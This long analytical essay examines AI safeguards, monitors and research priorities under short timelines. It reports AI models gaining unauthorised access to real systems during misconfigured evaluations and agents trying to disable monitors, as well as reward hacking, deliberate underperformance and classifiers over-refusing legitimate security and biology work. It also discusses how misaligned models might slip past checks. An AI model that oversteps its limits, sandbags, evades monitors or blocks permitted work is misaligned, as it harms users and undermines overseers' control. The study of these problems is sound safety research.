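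Checks tend to share blind spots when developers build them from the same model, train them on the same examples or give them the same information. Pairing a text classifier with a probe, as Anthropic's final system does, reduces this overlap because the probe reads activations instead of text.

An attacker makes matters worse by choosing which requests to send. Once attackers find a disguise that gets past the first check, they will keep using it, and protection then depends on how often the second check catches that disguise. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards both individually and together. Individual tests locate the weak component, while combined tests can reveal failures that arise only when components interact.

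### Grading a monitor without an answer key

A company can hire people to attack a filter, but it can't hire a misaligned model to do its best against a monitor, and real cases of misalignment are rare. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports misaligned behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, all of it aimed at finishing the user's task. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen completions to find ten cases. The true rate could be higher, because the reported figure includes only what the monitoring found.

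A company most wants to know its monitor's recall, the share of real cases the monitor catches, but it can't calculate this from the monitor's records alone. If the monitor has caught 30 cases, its records look the same whether there were only 30 to catch, which would mean perfect recall, or 100, which would mean recall of 30%.

OpenAI's monitor on its coding agents flagged everything that employees had reported, but employee reports are a weak test of how much the monitor misses. Suppose employees reported ten incidents and the monitor flagged all ten. Even if those ten were a random sample of everything that went wrong, we could be 95% confident only that the monitor catches at least 74% of incidents, since a monitor that catches 74% would flag all ten about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the ten aren't a random sample, because the incidents that employees notice, such as a deleted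 file or a strange message, are probably also the easiest for a monitor to find. The errors are correlated, as in the example of the two checks, and the comparison leaves out any incident that both the employees and the monitor missed.

Finding nothing is just as hard to interpret. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own past tests for models that were deliberately underperforming, and found none that reasoned openly about doing so. If a search of $n$ transcripts finds no cases, and the monitor has recall $q$, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below roughly

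$$\frac{3}{n\,q}$$

This puts the rate below about 0.11% if the monitor catches every case, but only below about 1.1% if it catches one in ten. Nobody knows the monitor's actual recall, $q$, and AISI acknowledges that models might be sandbagging in ways its monitor can't detect.

Because real cases are scarce, researchers create artificial ones. AISI instructed models to underperform and then tried to detect it. With small models, activation probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read the text did worse as tasks became harder. With a larger model using tools, both methods became less accurate. One reason may be that models make more genuine mistakes on hard tasks, and these are difficult to distinguish from deliberate underperformance. Models that AISI had trained to imitate weaker ones were harder to detect than models it had told to underperform.

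That last result limits what any such test can establish. Recall on artificial cases depends on how the testers produced them, and nobody knows which kind real misalignment would resemble, if either. OpenAI's tests include attempts by agents to evade or disable its monitors, according to Business Standard, and AISI has a team that attacks frontier companies' internal monitors. Both efforts are worthwhile because a monitor that fails an easy simulation will probably also fail against real misalignment. Passing is weaker evidence, and the result may not hold for the next model if that model's reasoning is less informative.

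### Weights outside the developer's control

External safeguards protect a model only if whoever runs it chooses to use them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers and monitors. AISI notes that people can also cheaply remove an openly released model's trained refusals, and that the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies it doesn't host. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

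The alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights during training. In October 2026 AISI assessed this approach for open-weight protein models and found that filtering the pretraining data was effective and selective but not necessarily durable, since further training could undo it. Filtering is still one of the few protections that stay with a model when it is copied.

Open-weight models also limit how long the safeguards on closed ones stay useful. AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If that pattern continues, even a perfect filter on a closed model would keep a given level of cyber ability out of general reach for only months. AISI calls this delay, during which defenders can prepare, an "adaptation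 buffer". Several months can help a software company fix its products, but it helps much less against biological weapons because countermeasures can take years to develop.

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights immediately has its full capabilities, without the safeguards around it. Filters do nothing to prevent theft, so protection against it depends entirely on the company's security.

### Tests with the safeguards off

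Evaluators have good reason to switch off a model's safeguards when they want to measure the most it can do. The sandbox then becomes the main barrier, and a mistake in setting it up can expose real systems. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from an evaluation of this kind.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anadolu Agency reported that the models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic later said it planned to work with METR on an independent review.

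AISI then had its own incident during a cyber evaluation, and ended every run within an hour of the alert. It reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 cases, across 10 runs, in which an agent had gone beyond the limits of the test. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. This count of cases is probably more complete than any a company can produce for millions of trajectories, because 122 runs are few enough for automated searches and experts to review together. About one run in 12 went out of bounds, which shows that a very low average rate in ordinary use can hide a much higher rate in a particular setting.

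This gap is easier to close than the one for open weights. An evaluator has to turn off refusals and blocking classifiers because they would spoil the measurement. A monitor that only watches the agent and alerts a person doesn't interfere with the result, so it can stay on. OpenAI has required such monitoring for its most capable models since August.

### Harm spread over many requests

A filter that judges one exchange at a time can miss a project whose parts all look harmless. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and each of the attacker's requests is of a type that attackers send twice as often as other people do. After one request, the odds that this user is an attacker are only about 1 in 5,000, too low for any sensible filter to act on. Each further request doubles the odds, so after 14 requests they have grown by a factor of 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, and the user is more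 likely than not to be an attacker. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the requests as independent, but the useful information is clearly in the series rather than in any one message.

A provider can compare a new request with earlier ones only if someone has kept them. Many business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider analyses prompts and answers and then discards them. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this because rules govern who may see their data, but it also prevents the provider from making that comparison.

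AI agents have made the problem more pressing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* describes an operation, documented by Anthropic in September 2026, that targeted about 50 organisations. In it, one AI agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Attackers also use credentials stolen from legitimate companies, which is hard to spot without a record of those companies' normal behaviour.

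Anthropic first responded by ending the exemption for its most capable models. Starting with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it required organisations that had zero data retention to let their data be stored for 30 days. Many regulated firms found it difficult to use the model on those terms.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers on a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and opened it as a public beta in November 2026. Each customer stores the record of its traffic in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems read a rolling window of that record, looking across sessions and accounts for patterns such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, or an agent going beyond what its user intended. On Amazon's and Google's platforms, the cloud provider runs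 the safeguards and the data stays within the provider's environment.

When the system finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert about one incident, for the customer's security team. (This is unrelated to the safety cases that developers write to argue that a whole system is safe.) The alert contains no prompts or answers, so the customer's staff have to look up the conversation themselves. No employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider reviews the content.

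Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but customers pay their cloud provider to store, read and move the data. They also need people to deal with the alerts, because the customer is now responsible for the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A large bank already has a team for this, but a small firm may let the alerts pile up.

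The design also has drawbacks for safety. Anthropic doesn't use the data to train its classifiers, so an attack that appears in one customer's records can't directly improve the filter that protects everyone else. An attacker who spreads a project over several companies' accounts would presumably be harder to spot, since each company holds its own part of the record. Sending the alert to the customer works well if an outsider has stolen a password or an agent has misbehaved, but badly if the organisation itself is doing the harm. Anthropic limits the service to eligible customers, which should make that case rare.

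OpenAI has taken a slightly different approach with Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains that the system sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying prompts or answers. OpenAI therefore learns that something is wrong even if the customer would prefer it not to, so this approach deals better with dishonest customers. How well either system detects harm is unknown because both are too new for outsiders to have tested.

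### What legitimate researchers lose

A stricter filter mostly burdens people whose work resembles an attack. On Fable 5, Anthropic expected to block hacking, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) and bug bounties, all of which are routine for security professionals. It acknowledges that the legitimate and harmful versions of this work differ only in who does it and with whose permission. A classifier can't determine that from the request, so Anthropic planned to keep blocking this work until it had better ways to give access only to people it could trust.

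The blocking works on ordinary requests. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 on cyber evaluations because it falls back to that model for cyber work. A defender looking for flaws in a hospital's network therefore gets the weaker model too. An attacker refused by Fable 5 could have gone to Grok 4.5 and spent $24, by FAR.AI's estimate.

An average refusal rate doesn't show this. Anthropic's newest constitutional classifiers refuse 0.05% of all traffic. If researchers in the affected fields send 0.1% of the traffic and all the refusals fall on them, the classifiers refuse half of their requests. According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommended in November 2026 that developers test for unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. The useful figure here would be the refusal rate for working biologists and security researchers on the questions they actually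 ask.

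## How should time to deployment count when choosing a research agenda?

A simple formula can show how much an agenda's speed matters compared with its benefit and the chance that someone else would have done the work anyway.

### The value of an agenda

Let $V$ be the expected value of a research agenda:

$$V = s \times a \times b \times c \times P(T > t)$$

The research produces a working technique with probability $s$, and developers then adopt it with probability $a$. Adoption brings a benefit $b$, measured in the same unit for every agenda. The counterfactual share, $c$, is the fraction of that benefit that would not have happened anyway. If there is an 80% chance that a company's own staff would have built the same filter, $c$ is 20% for an outside researcher who builds it.

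The research time and the adoption lag add up to $t$, and $T$ is the time until the deadline, after which the work no longer helps. Nobody knows $T$, so the last term of the formula is the probability that $T$ is longer than $t$. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

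The simplest distribution for $T$ is the exponential one. It assumes that as long as the deadline hasn't arrived, the chance that it arrives within the next year stays the same. If the mean is $m$ years,

$$P(T > t) = e^{-t/m}$$

If the mean time to the deadline is five years, there is an 82% chance that the deadline is more than one year away and a 45% chance that it is more than four.

### A worked example

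The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any real agenda.

| Term | Agenda A: an external safeguard | Agenda B: a training-side technique |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, $s$ | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance of adoption, $a$ | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Benefit, $b$ | 1 | 10 |
| Counterfactual share, $c$ | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Research time plus adoption lag, $t$ | 1 year | 4 years |

Multiplying the first four terms gives 0.096 for A and 0.8 for B, so

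$$V_A = 0.096\,e^{-1/m}, \qquad V_B = 0.8\,e^{-4/m}$$

Agenda A is worth more when $V_A > V_B$. Dividing both sides by $0.096\,e^{-4/m}$ and taking logarithms gives

$$e^{3/m} > 8.33 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{3}{m} > 2.12 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m < 1.4$$

The fast agenda, A, is therefore worth more only if the mean time to the deadline is below about 1.4 years, which implies roughly an even chance that the deadline arrives within a year. With a mean of five years, B is worth over four times as much as A.

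Now suppose that other people would rarely do A's work either, so that its counterfactual share is also 0.8. The first four terms for A then multiply to 0.384, and the condition becomes

$$e^{3/m} > 2.08 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m < 4.1$$

This change moves the crossover from 1.4 years to 4.1. If A instead kept its low counterfactual share and took no time, the crossover would move only to 1.9. Someone choosing among fast projects may therefore gain more by picking one that others neglect than by finishing a year sooner.

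The result also depends heavily on B's benefit of 10, which is the hardest number to defend because nobody can measure the benefit of a technique that doesn't exist yet. If B's benefit were only 1.2, the first four terms would be equal for both agendas, and A would be the better choice whatever the deadline because it is faster. The three-year gap is also questionable. Measured adoption lags did not clearly differ between external safeguards and training methods, so most of the gap would have to come from research time.

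The counterfactual share needs some care as well, because other people may do the work later instead of never. Suppose that a company would certainly have deployed A's safeguard a year later. The research then makes a difference only if the deadline falls within that year, and the counterfactual share is

$$c = 1 - e^{-1/m}$$

This is 18% if the mean is five years and 51% if it is 1.4 years. A head start is worth more when the deadline is near, and in this version A is the better choice if $m$ is below about two years.

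### When does the work stop helping?

People disagree about the deadline partly because they have different events in mind. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo proposes the "point of no return", the day we lose most of our ability to reduce the risk from AI. He expects this loss to be more gradual than a single day suggests, and thinks it could come years before AI noticeably speeds up world economic growth. For example, an AI system might need to win over only a few powerful people, while faster growth requires new products, factories and time for businesses to change.

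Ord uses a more visible threshold, AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chooses it because plans that mature later are likely to be disrupted. *Timelines to what?*, a post from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, objects to using any single date because some of the most important decisions about AI have probably been made already, and others may come after the milestones that forecasters usually discuss.

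The deadline also depends on the safeguard. A filter on a closed model loses much of its value once an open-weight model offers the same dangerous help. A monitor on a company's own agents stays useful as long as those agents could do harm and the monitor can still detect it. Two researchers who agree about the pace of AI could therefore need different deadlines if they work on different safeguards.

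### From a forecast to a value of m

The AI Futures Project forecasts when the leading AI company will have an "Automated Coder", meaning AI so useful for coding that the company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Its model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

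The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports expert forecasts for a much more demanding milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count as AGI, a commercial system must beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

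To turn a forecast into $m$, we can pretend that the milestone is the deadline and that the distribution is exponential. If the forecast gives probability $F$ of arrival within $t$ years, then

$$m = \frac{-t}{\ln(1-F)}$$

Times in the table are measured from January 2027, and a year without a month means the end of that year. The last column shows B's value divided by A's, first using A's original counterfactual share and then using the higher one.

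| Forecast | Milestone | Chance of arrival | Implied $m$, in years | B's value divided by A's ($c_A$ = 0.2; 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030; 80% by January 2035 | 3.3; 5.0 | 3.3 to 4.6; 0.8 to 1.1 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, as summarised by Coefficient Giving | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% by September 2028; 50% by March 2031 | About 6 from either | 5.1; 1.3 |
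| Ord | AI able to take over if misaligned, with research progress doubled | 50% by 2038 | 17 | 7.0; 1.8 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI that most of the panel recognises | 20% by 2039; 40% by 2050; 60% by 2065 | 58; 47; 43 | 7.8 to 7.9; 1.9 to 2.0 |

With A's original counterfactual share, B is worth more in every row. With the higher share, the choice depends on the forecast, and A is worth more on the earlier of Halstead's two dates. Several rows give more than one value of $m$ because the forecasts aren't exponential.

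The milestones probably distort these values in opposite directions. An Automated Coder could arrive some time before the work stops helping, which would make $m$ too short. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a system to be affordable and excel in every office job, and a model could be dangerous long before that, which would make $m$ too long. The AI Futures Project also assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a pause by companies or governments would lengthen its timelines.

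### How much the forecasts have moved

Several forecasters moved to much shorter timelines in November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. The most influential new evidence was a report that METR published on 5 November, after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check how strong it is.

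TheZvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* disagrees with the AI Futures Project's newest update and puts the chance of a superintelligence that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. A 50% chance within one year would make $m$ about 1.4, almost exactly the original crossover. So in this example, fast work that others would probably do anyway is the better choice only under the shortest of these forecasts.

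Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers evidence against such short timelines. It uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI completes in real work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. From June to October, the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the fast forecasts predicted. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company METR studied.

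The expert panel, by contrast, may have underestimated the pace of progress. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

Some prominent predictions can't be converted at all. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. He gave no probability for the new dates, and has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of experts and found that all had shortened their estimates and that none seemed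 especially reliable.

### Planning for more than one timeline

A researcher who can't choose between forecasts should calculate each agenda's value under each forecast and average them. If $m$ is equally likely to be 1.4 years or 50 years, agenda A averages 0.07 and B averages 0.39. The 50-year forecast largely determines this result because B is far ahead under it, while the two agendas are nearly tied under the 1.4-year forecast.

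This assumes a given reduction in risk is equally achievable on every timeline. Coefficient Giving argues that a person can often achieve more if AI arrives soon, because fewer people are working on the problem and the companies and techniques involved are easier to predict. The post starts from Greenblatt's rough view of when the important decisions will happen and gives extra weight to the early ones.

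| Period | Share of important decisions | Weight for how much one person can achieve | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

These shares can replace the exponential deadline in the worked example. If both agendas start in January 2027 and decisions are spread evenly within each period, the weighted shares imply that A is in service for about 78% of the remaining decisions and B for 44%. B is still worth almost five times as much as A if A's counterfactual share is 0.2, but if that share is 0.8, the values are closer, at 0.35 for B and 0.30 for A. When others neglect an agenda, both the early weights and the counterfactual share rise, so anyone using both has to avoid counting the neglect twice.

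The post acknowledges that its weights may be quite wrong, since they come from a survey about a slightly different question. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes a case for aiming somewhat later. It estimates that preventing an AI takeover is worth 30% to 50% more if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 rather than in 2027, largely because a rushed transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. It still suggests that people who can start useful work immediately should probably aim at short timelines, while funders should aim closer to 2035. The note calls some of its inputs "illegible guesses" and says that a slightly different model could reverse the comparison.

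### Safeguards that models outgrow

The formula assumes that a technique keeps working once developers adopt it. Suppose that A's safeguard lasts $d$ years on average before models outgrow it, and that it has to be working when the deadline arrives. If its lifetime is also exponential, the chance that the deadline comes before the safeguard fails is

$$\frac{d}{d+m}$$

and we multiply A's value by this. A safeguard that lasts two years on average keeps 29% of its value if $m$ is five years. If B's technique doesn't wear out, the crossover with the higher counterfactual share falls from 4.1 years to 2.1.

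Maintenance can lengthen $d$, so a classifier may last as long as somebody keeps retraining it. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is more fragile, because a single new model can weaken it.

A safeguard's lifetime and the deadline are probably linked. According to Forethought, the most viable ways to prevent a takeover use weaker, trusted models to constrain stronger ones, and these methods work less well if capabilities rise quickly. If so, safeguards stop working soonest when capabilities rise quickly, which is also when a fast agenda seems most attractive. The calculation undervalues filters against misuse, though, because they prevent harm every day they run, even if they fail before the deadline.

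### Buying time for slower work

An external safeguard might also postpone the deadline. Suppose A's safeguard, once in service, keeps models under control for one extra year. Agenda B would then arrive in time if the original deadline were more than three years away, rather than more than four. With $m$ at five years, this raises B's chance of arriving in time from 45% to 55% and adds 0.08 to its value. After allowing for what others would have done, A has a 0.096 probability of creating that extra year, which adds about 0.008 to A's value of 0.079.

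An extra 10% isn't much, but the same year would help every slow agenda. If there were ten agendas like B, the added time would be worth nearly as much as A's direct benefit. The added time would be worth nothing if everyone had left slow research for fast projects.

The extra time could be especially useful if it let researchers use AI for safety work. On short timelines, Forethought expects little time between AI that can do this work under control and AI that far surpasses people. A monitor that kept the earlier AI safe to use for longer would let researchers get more safety work from it.

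Safeguards can also leave less time for alignment research. Anthropic's policy required stronger protections before Claude Opus 4 could be released, so the classifiers that helped provide them arguably brought the release forward. OpenAI resumed paused training after improving its monitoring. Whether a safeguard postpones the deadline therefore depends on what the company would have done without it.

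### Pressure and automated research

Companies can adopt techniques faster in an emergency. For example, A's year might be split evenly between research and adoption, and B's four years might include three of research and one of adoption. If the pressure of an emergency halves both adoption times, the gap between the agendas falls from 3 years to 2.75, and the original crossover moves only from 1.4 to 1.3 years. The effect is small because B spends most of its time in research, and pressure on a company does little to speed up research elsewhere. Pressure could matter more by raising the chance of adoption, particularly for a technique that is ready when an incident happens.

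If AI doubled the speed of research on both agendas, A would take nine months and B two and a half years, and the crossover would fall to about 0.8 years. But the same AI would presumably speed up work on more capable models. If $m$ also fell by half, from 5 years to 2.5, B would be worth 4.1 times as much as A instead of 4.6 times, because the faster research and the nearer deadline would almost cancel out. Adoption would then take 40% of B's time instead of 25%, because companies would still need just as long to decide, test and install.

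Slow research may also have value before it is finished. Nesov's *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that people can hand partial work to AI researchers, who will need to know which directions are worth pursuing. One commenter on the post guesses that short timelines still make such research only about a tenth as useful. If B keeps a tenth of its value when it misses the deadline, then with $m$ at one year, B rises from 0.015 to 0.093, well above A's 0.035.

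That tenth depends on having made enough progress to hand over, which is doubtful if the deadline arrives within months. It also depends on AI researchers that people can trust, and on someone giving them the computing power to continue. According to another reply, company leaders are unlikely to assign their AI workforce to an agenda they don't respect, and projects that are mostly engineering should wait until AI makes engineering easy. If so, many filters and monitors would have a lower counterfactual share, since AI workers could soon build them anyway.

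## Should more alignment researchers work on external safeguards?

The argument for favouring external safeguards has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI systems may arrive soon.
2. Safety research helps only if developers are using its results by then.
3. Developers adopt external safeguards sooner than other safety techniques.
4. Alignment researchers should therefore favour external safeguards.

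Published strategies from people at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apollo Research support parts of this argument, but none includes all of it. All three also depend on decisions about training.

### Powerful systems may come soon

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* suggests that models that can automate much of AI research are plausibly a couple of years away. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn plans for AI that can replace a top researcher at a leading AI company by 2027.

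Expert forecasts differ by decades, so these dates could all be much too early. Hobbhahn argues that a chance above 10% is enough to make a plan necessary. That seems right, but it only shows that some researchers should prepare for an early arrival, not how many.

An early arrival might also be a reason to do something other than technical research. Commenters on Hobbhahn's post objected that it leaves almost everything to the companies and assumes that governments won't react in time. One wanted campaigners to have an AI safety treaty ready in case governments suddenly became alarmed. *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal of this kind, in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all the existing ones, and put them in data centres that both sides can audit. Few researchers could do policy work as well as they do research, but a funder can choose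 which of the two to support.

### Only work in use will help

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some approaches to safety could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but they doubt that these will be ready in time. They prefer an "anytime" approach, whose protections the company could put in place quickly if it had to. Anthropic's essay argues more bluntly that a definitive understanding of alignment could easily take many years and that competition won't allow companies to wait. The same worry has already changed some research plans. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has moved away from agent foundations, which tries to define concepts such as "agency" and "optimisation" rigorously. The institute had long been a leading supporter of that work but came to doubt that it would produce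 significant results in time.

Unfinished research can still be useful if AI systems can continue it. Hobbhahn suggests that people who expect this might do better to write a hundred project proposals for AI to carry out than to run many experiments themselves, though he admits he hasn't thought the idea through.

Anthropic's essay points out that if the AIs that take over the research are misaligned, people either can't use their best tools or use them and fail to notice the sabotage. The handover therefore needs checks that already work, as well as good ideas to hand over. Researchers who work on slow ideas are relying on someone else to build the checks.

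### External safeguards arrive first

The adoption record doesn't clearly support this premise, since external safeguards and training methods had the same median lag. The three strategies don't rely on it either. Shah and colleagues look for protections that a developer can easily add to the way it already builds models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback fits that description as well as a filter does.

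Google DeepMind's strategy against misalignment starts with training. The company would use AI to help people judge a model's work, train the model on those judgements, and look for situations where it needs more of them. Monitoring and access limits are a second defence in case the training fails, and are designed as if the model were an untrusted insider.

Hobbhahn gives external safeguards a larger role. If a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing, his main defence is detailed monitoring of its reasoning and actions, backed up by control methods that would work without readable reasoning. If the reasoning is unreadable, those control methods become the main defence and monitoring becomes the backup. But his plan begins with how the model is built. He wants companies to keep reasoning readable even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses and makes high-stakes uses five times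 as expensive.

The essay on bumpers is named after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Anthropic would fine-tune a model, then audit it several times with different methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit found signs of misalignment, staff would look for the cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again. Once the model passed, Anthropic would release it gradually and keep monitoring it, looking for a cause again if serious warning signs appeared. In a small example from the essay, tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found reward hacking in programming tasks, and adjustments to the fine-tuning partly corrected it.

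Only the monitoring after release is clearly an external safeguard. The audits are done from outside the model, but their purpose is to determine when Anthropic should retrain it.

### When to trust a model that passes

The essay expects that about half a dozen good checks would catch any dangerous misalignment in an early human-level system, though no single check would be reliable enough. It also concedes that repeating the loop could eventually select a model that evades the checks. A simple calculation shows when this becomes a problem. Let $g$ be the chance that one attempt at training produces an aligned model, and let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a misaligned model passes every check. If aligned models always pass and the developer stops at the first model that does, the chance that this model is misaligned is

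$$\frac{(1-g)\,\varepsilon}{g+(1-g)\,\varepsilon}$$

Suppose every aligned model passes the developer's checks, and so do 1% of misaligned models. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, the developer needs about two attempts on average, and the model that passes has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, the developer needs about 50 attempts, and the chance rises to about 50%. A model that passes after dozens of failures therefore deserves far more suspicion than one that passes on the second try, even though the checks are the same.

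According to the essay, a full set of excellent checks could plausibly survive thousands of rounds. By this calculation, that would require misaligned models to get through much less than once in several thousand attempts, which would be extremely hard to demonstrate. Repairs could also weaken the checks over time if they remove the warning sign but leave the cause.

These strategies support a narrower claim than the original premise. When time is short, it makes sense to work on techniques that developers can add to the models they already know how to build. These techniques include most external safeguards, but also much training research.

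### Where safety research goes now

Speed would be a poor reason to choose a topic that many people already work on. Research on AI safety has grown. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of all papers accepted by the publication venues it covered. By 2025 there were 1,282, or 6.4%. The sharpest rise was from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five leading AI companies and six American universities. It found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies increasingly focused their research on alignment and testing before release, and gave less attention to problems in deployed systems, such as bias.

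This doesn't mean that companies neglect external safeguards. The deployment problems in the study include errors in healthcare and finance, misinformation, and addictive features. A filter that blocks weapons questions addresses none of these. Staff who keep a classifier running may also write few papers about it.

Delaney and colleagues give a more detailed breakdown for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They sorted 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 by topic, then predicted what the companies would do next.

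| Research area | Papers | What the companies would probably do next |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Continue, mainly with methods that pay off soon |
| Mechanistic interpretability: translating a model's internal workings into concepts people understand | 19 | Continue |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Continue |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Continue |
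| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Somewhat more |
| Honest AI | 3 | Somewhat more |
| Unlearning | 2 | Somewhat more |
| AI control | 0 | Somewhat more, if outsiders showed that it was promising |
| Safety by design: new kinds of AI with stronger theoretical reasons to expect safety | 2 | Little |
| Model organisms: simple models made misaligned for study | 1 | Little |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Little |

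Training methods clearly dominate, but the count understates how common external safeguards were. It left out work on reducing risks from deployed models, and it couldn't include unpublished research. Companies have a particular reason not to publish robustness research, because attackers could read it.

None of these sources gives the number of people working on external safeguards. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that companies track how many researchers they have and how they allocate computing power, and that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals published. If companies broke those figures down by type of safety work, researchers could see which topics were crowded.

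### Companies may build them anyway

Delaney and colleagues warn that funders who ignore companies' plans may pay for work the companies would have done themselves. They looked for three motives companies might have for safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation and a more useful product. A filter against misuse can serve all three, so the warning applies strongly to anyone outside a company who wants to build another.

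It applies less well to AI control. At the time, the three companies had published nothing on the subject, and Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper explicitly about it, from Redwood Research. They found no regulation that encouraged such work. They also speculated that a company might not want publicity for a technique that assumes its own models could have bad intentions. OpenAI began monitoring its coding agents only after Redwood's paper came out, and we can't tell whether it would have done so without the paper.

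An outside researcher is therefore more likely to make a difference by working on monitors for misaligned agents than on filters for dangerous questions. But that advantage may be shrinking, since the incidents of 2026 gave companies a strong reason of their own to build such monitors.

### Models may outgrow the checks

In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd objects that Hobbhahn's post lays out fairly complete plans only for control and interpretability, which "only aid and backstop alignment". Herd wants better plans for aligning the first human-level systems. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post makes the same complaint more bluntly, writing that control "only works until it fails". The commenter adds that evaluations and readable reasoning are useful only if people stop deploying a capable model when they find it scheming, which a company racing its competitors may not do.

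The defenders largely accept that external safeguards will work only for a limited time. Anthropic's essay predicts that its two main assumptions will start to fail once models reason much better than people. Existing methods might no longer align such a model, and the model might get around the checks in ways no human tester had thought of. Shah and colleagues leave new risks from superintelligence to future work. They assume that AI won't improve in sudden jumps, so developers can prepare for the next few steps and learn from each one.

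One reply is that monitors will improve too. Shah and colleagues expect this because a more capable model can also be a better monitor. The reply is only partly convincing, since a monitor capable enough to understand a very advanced model may be just as hard to trust as that model.

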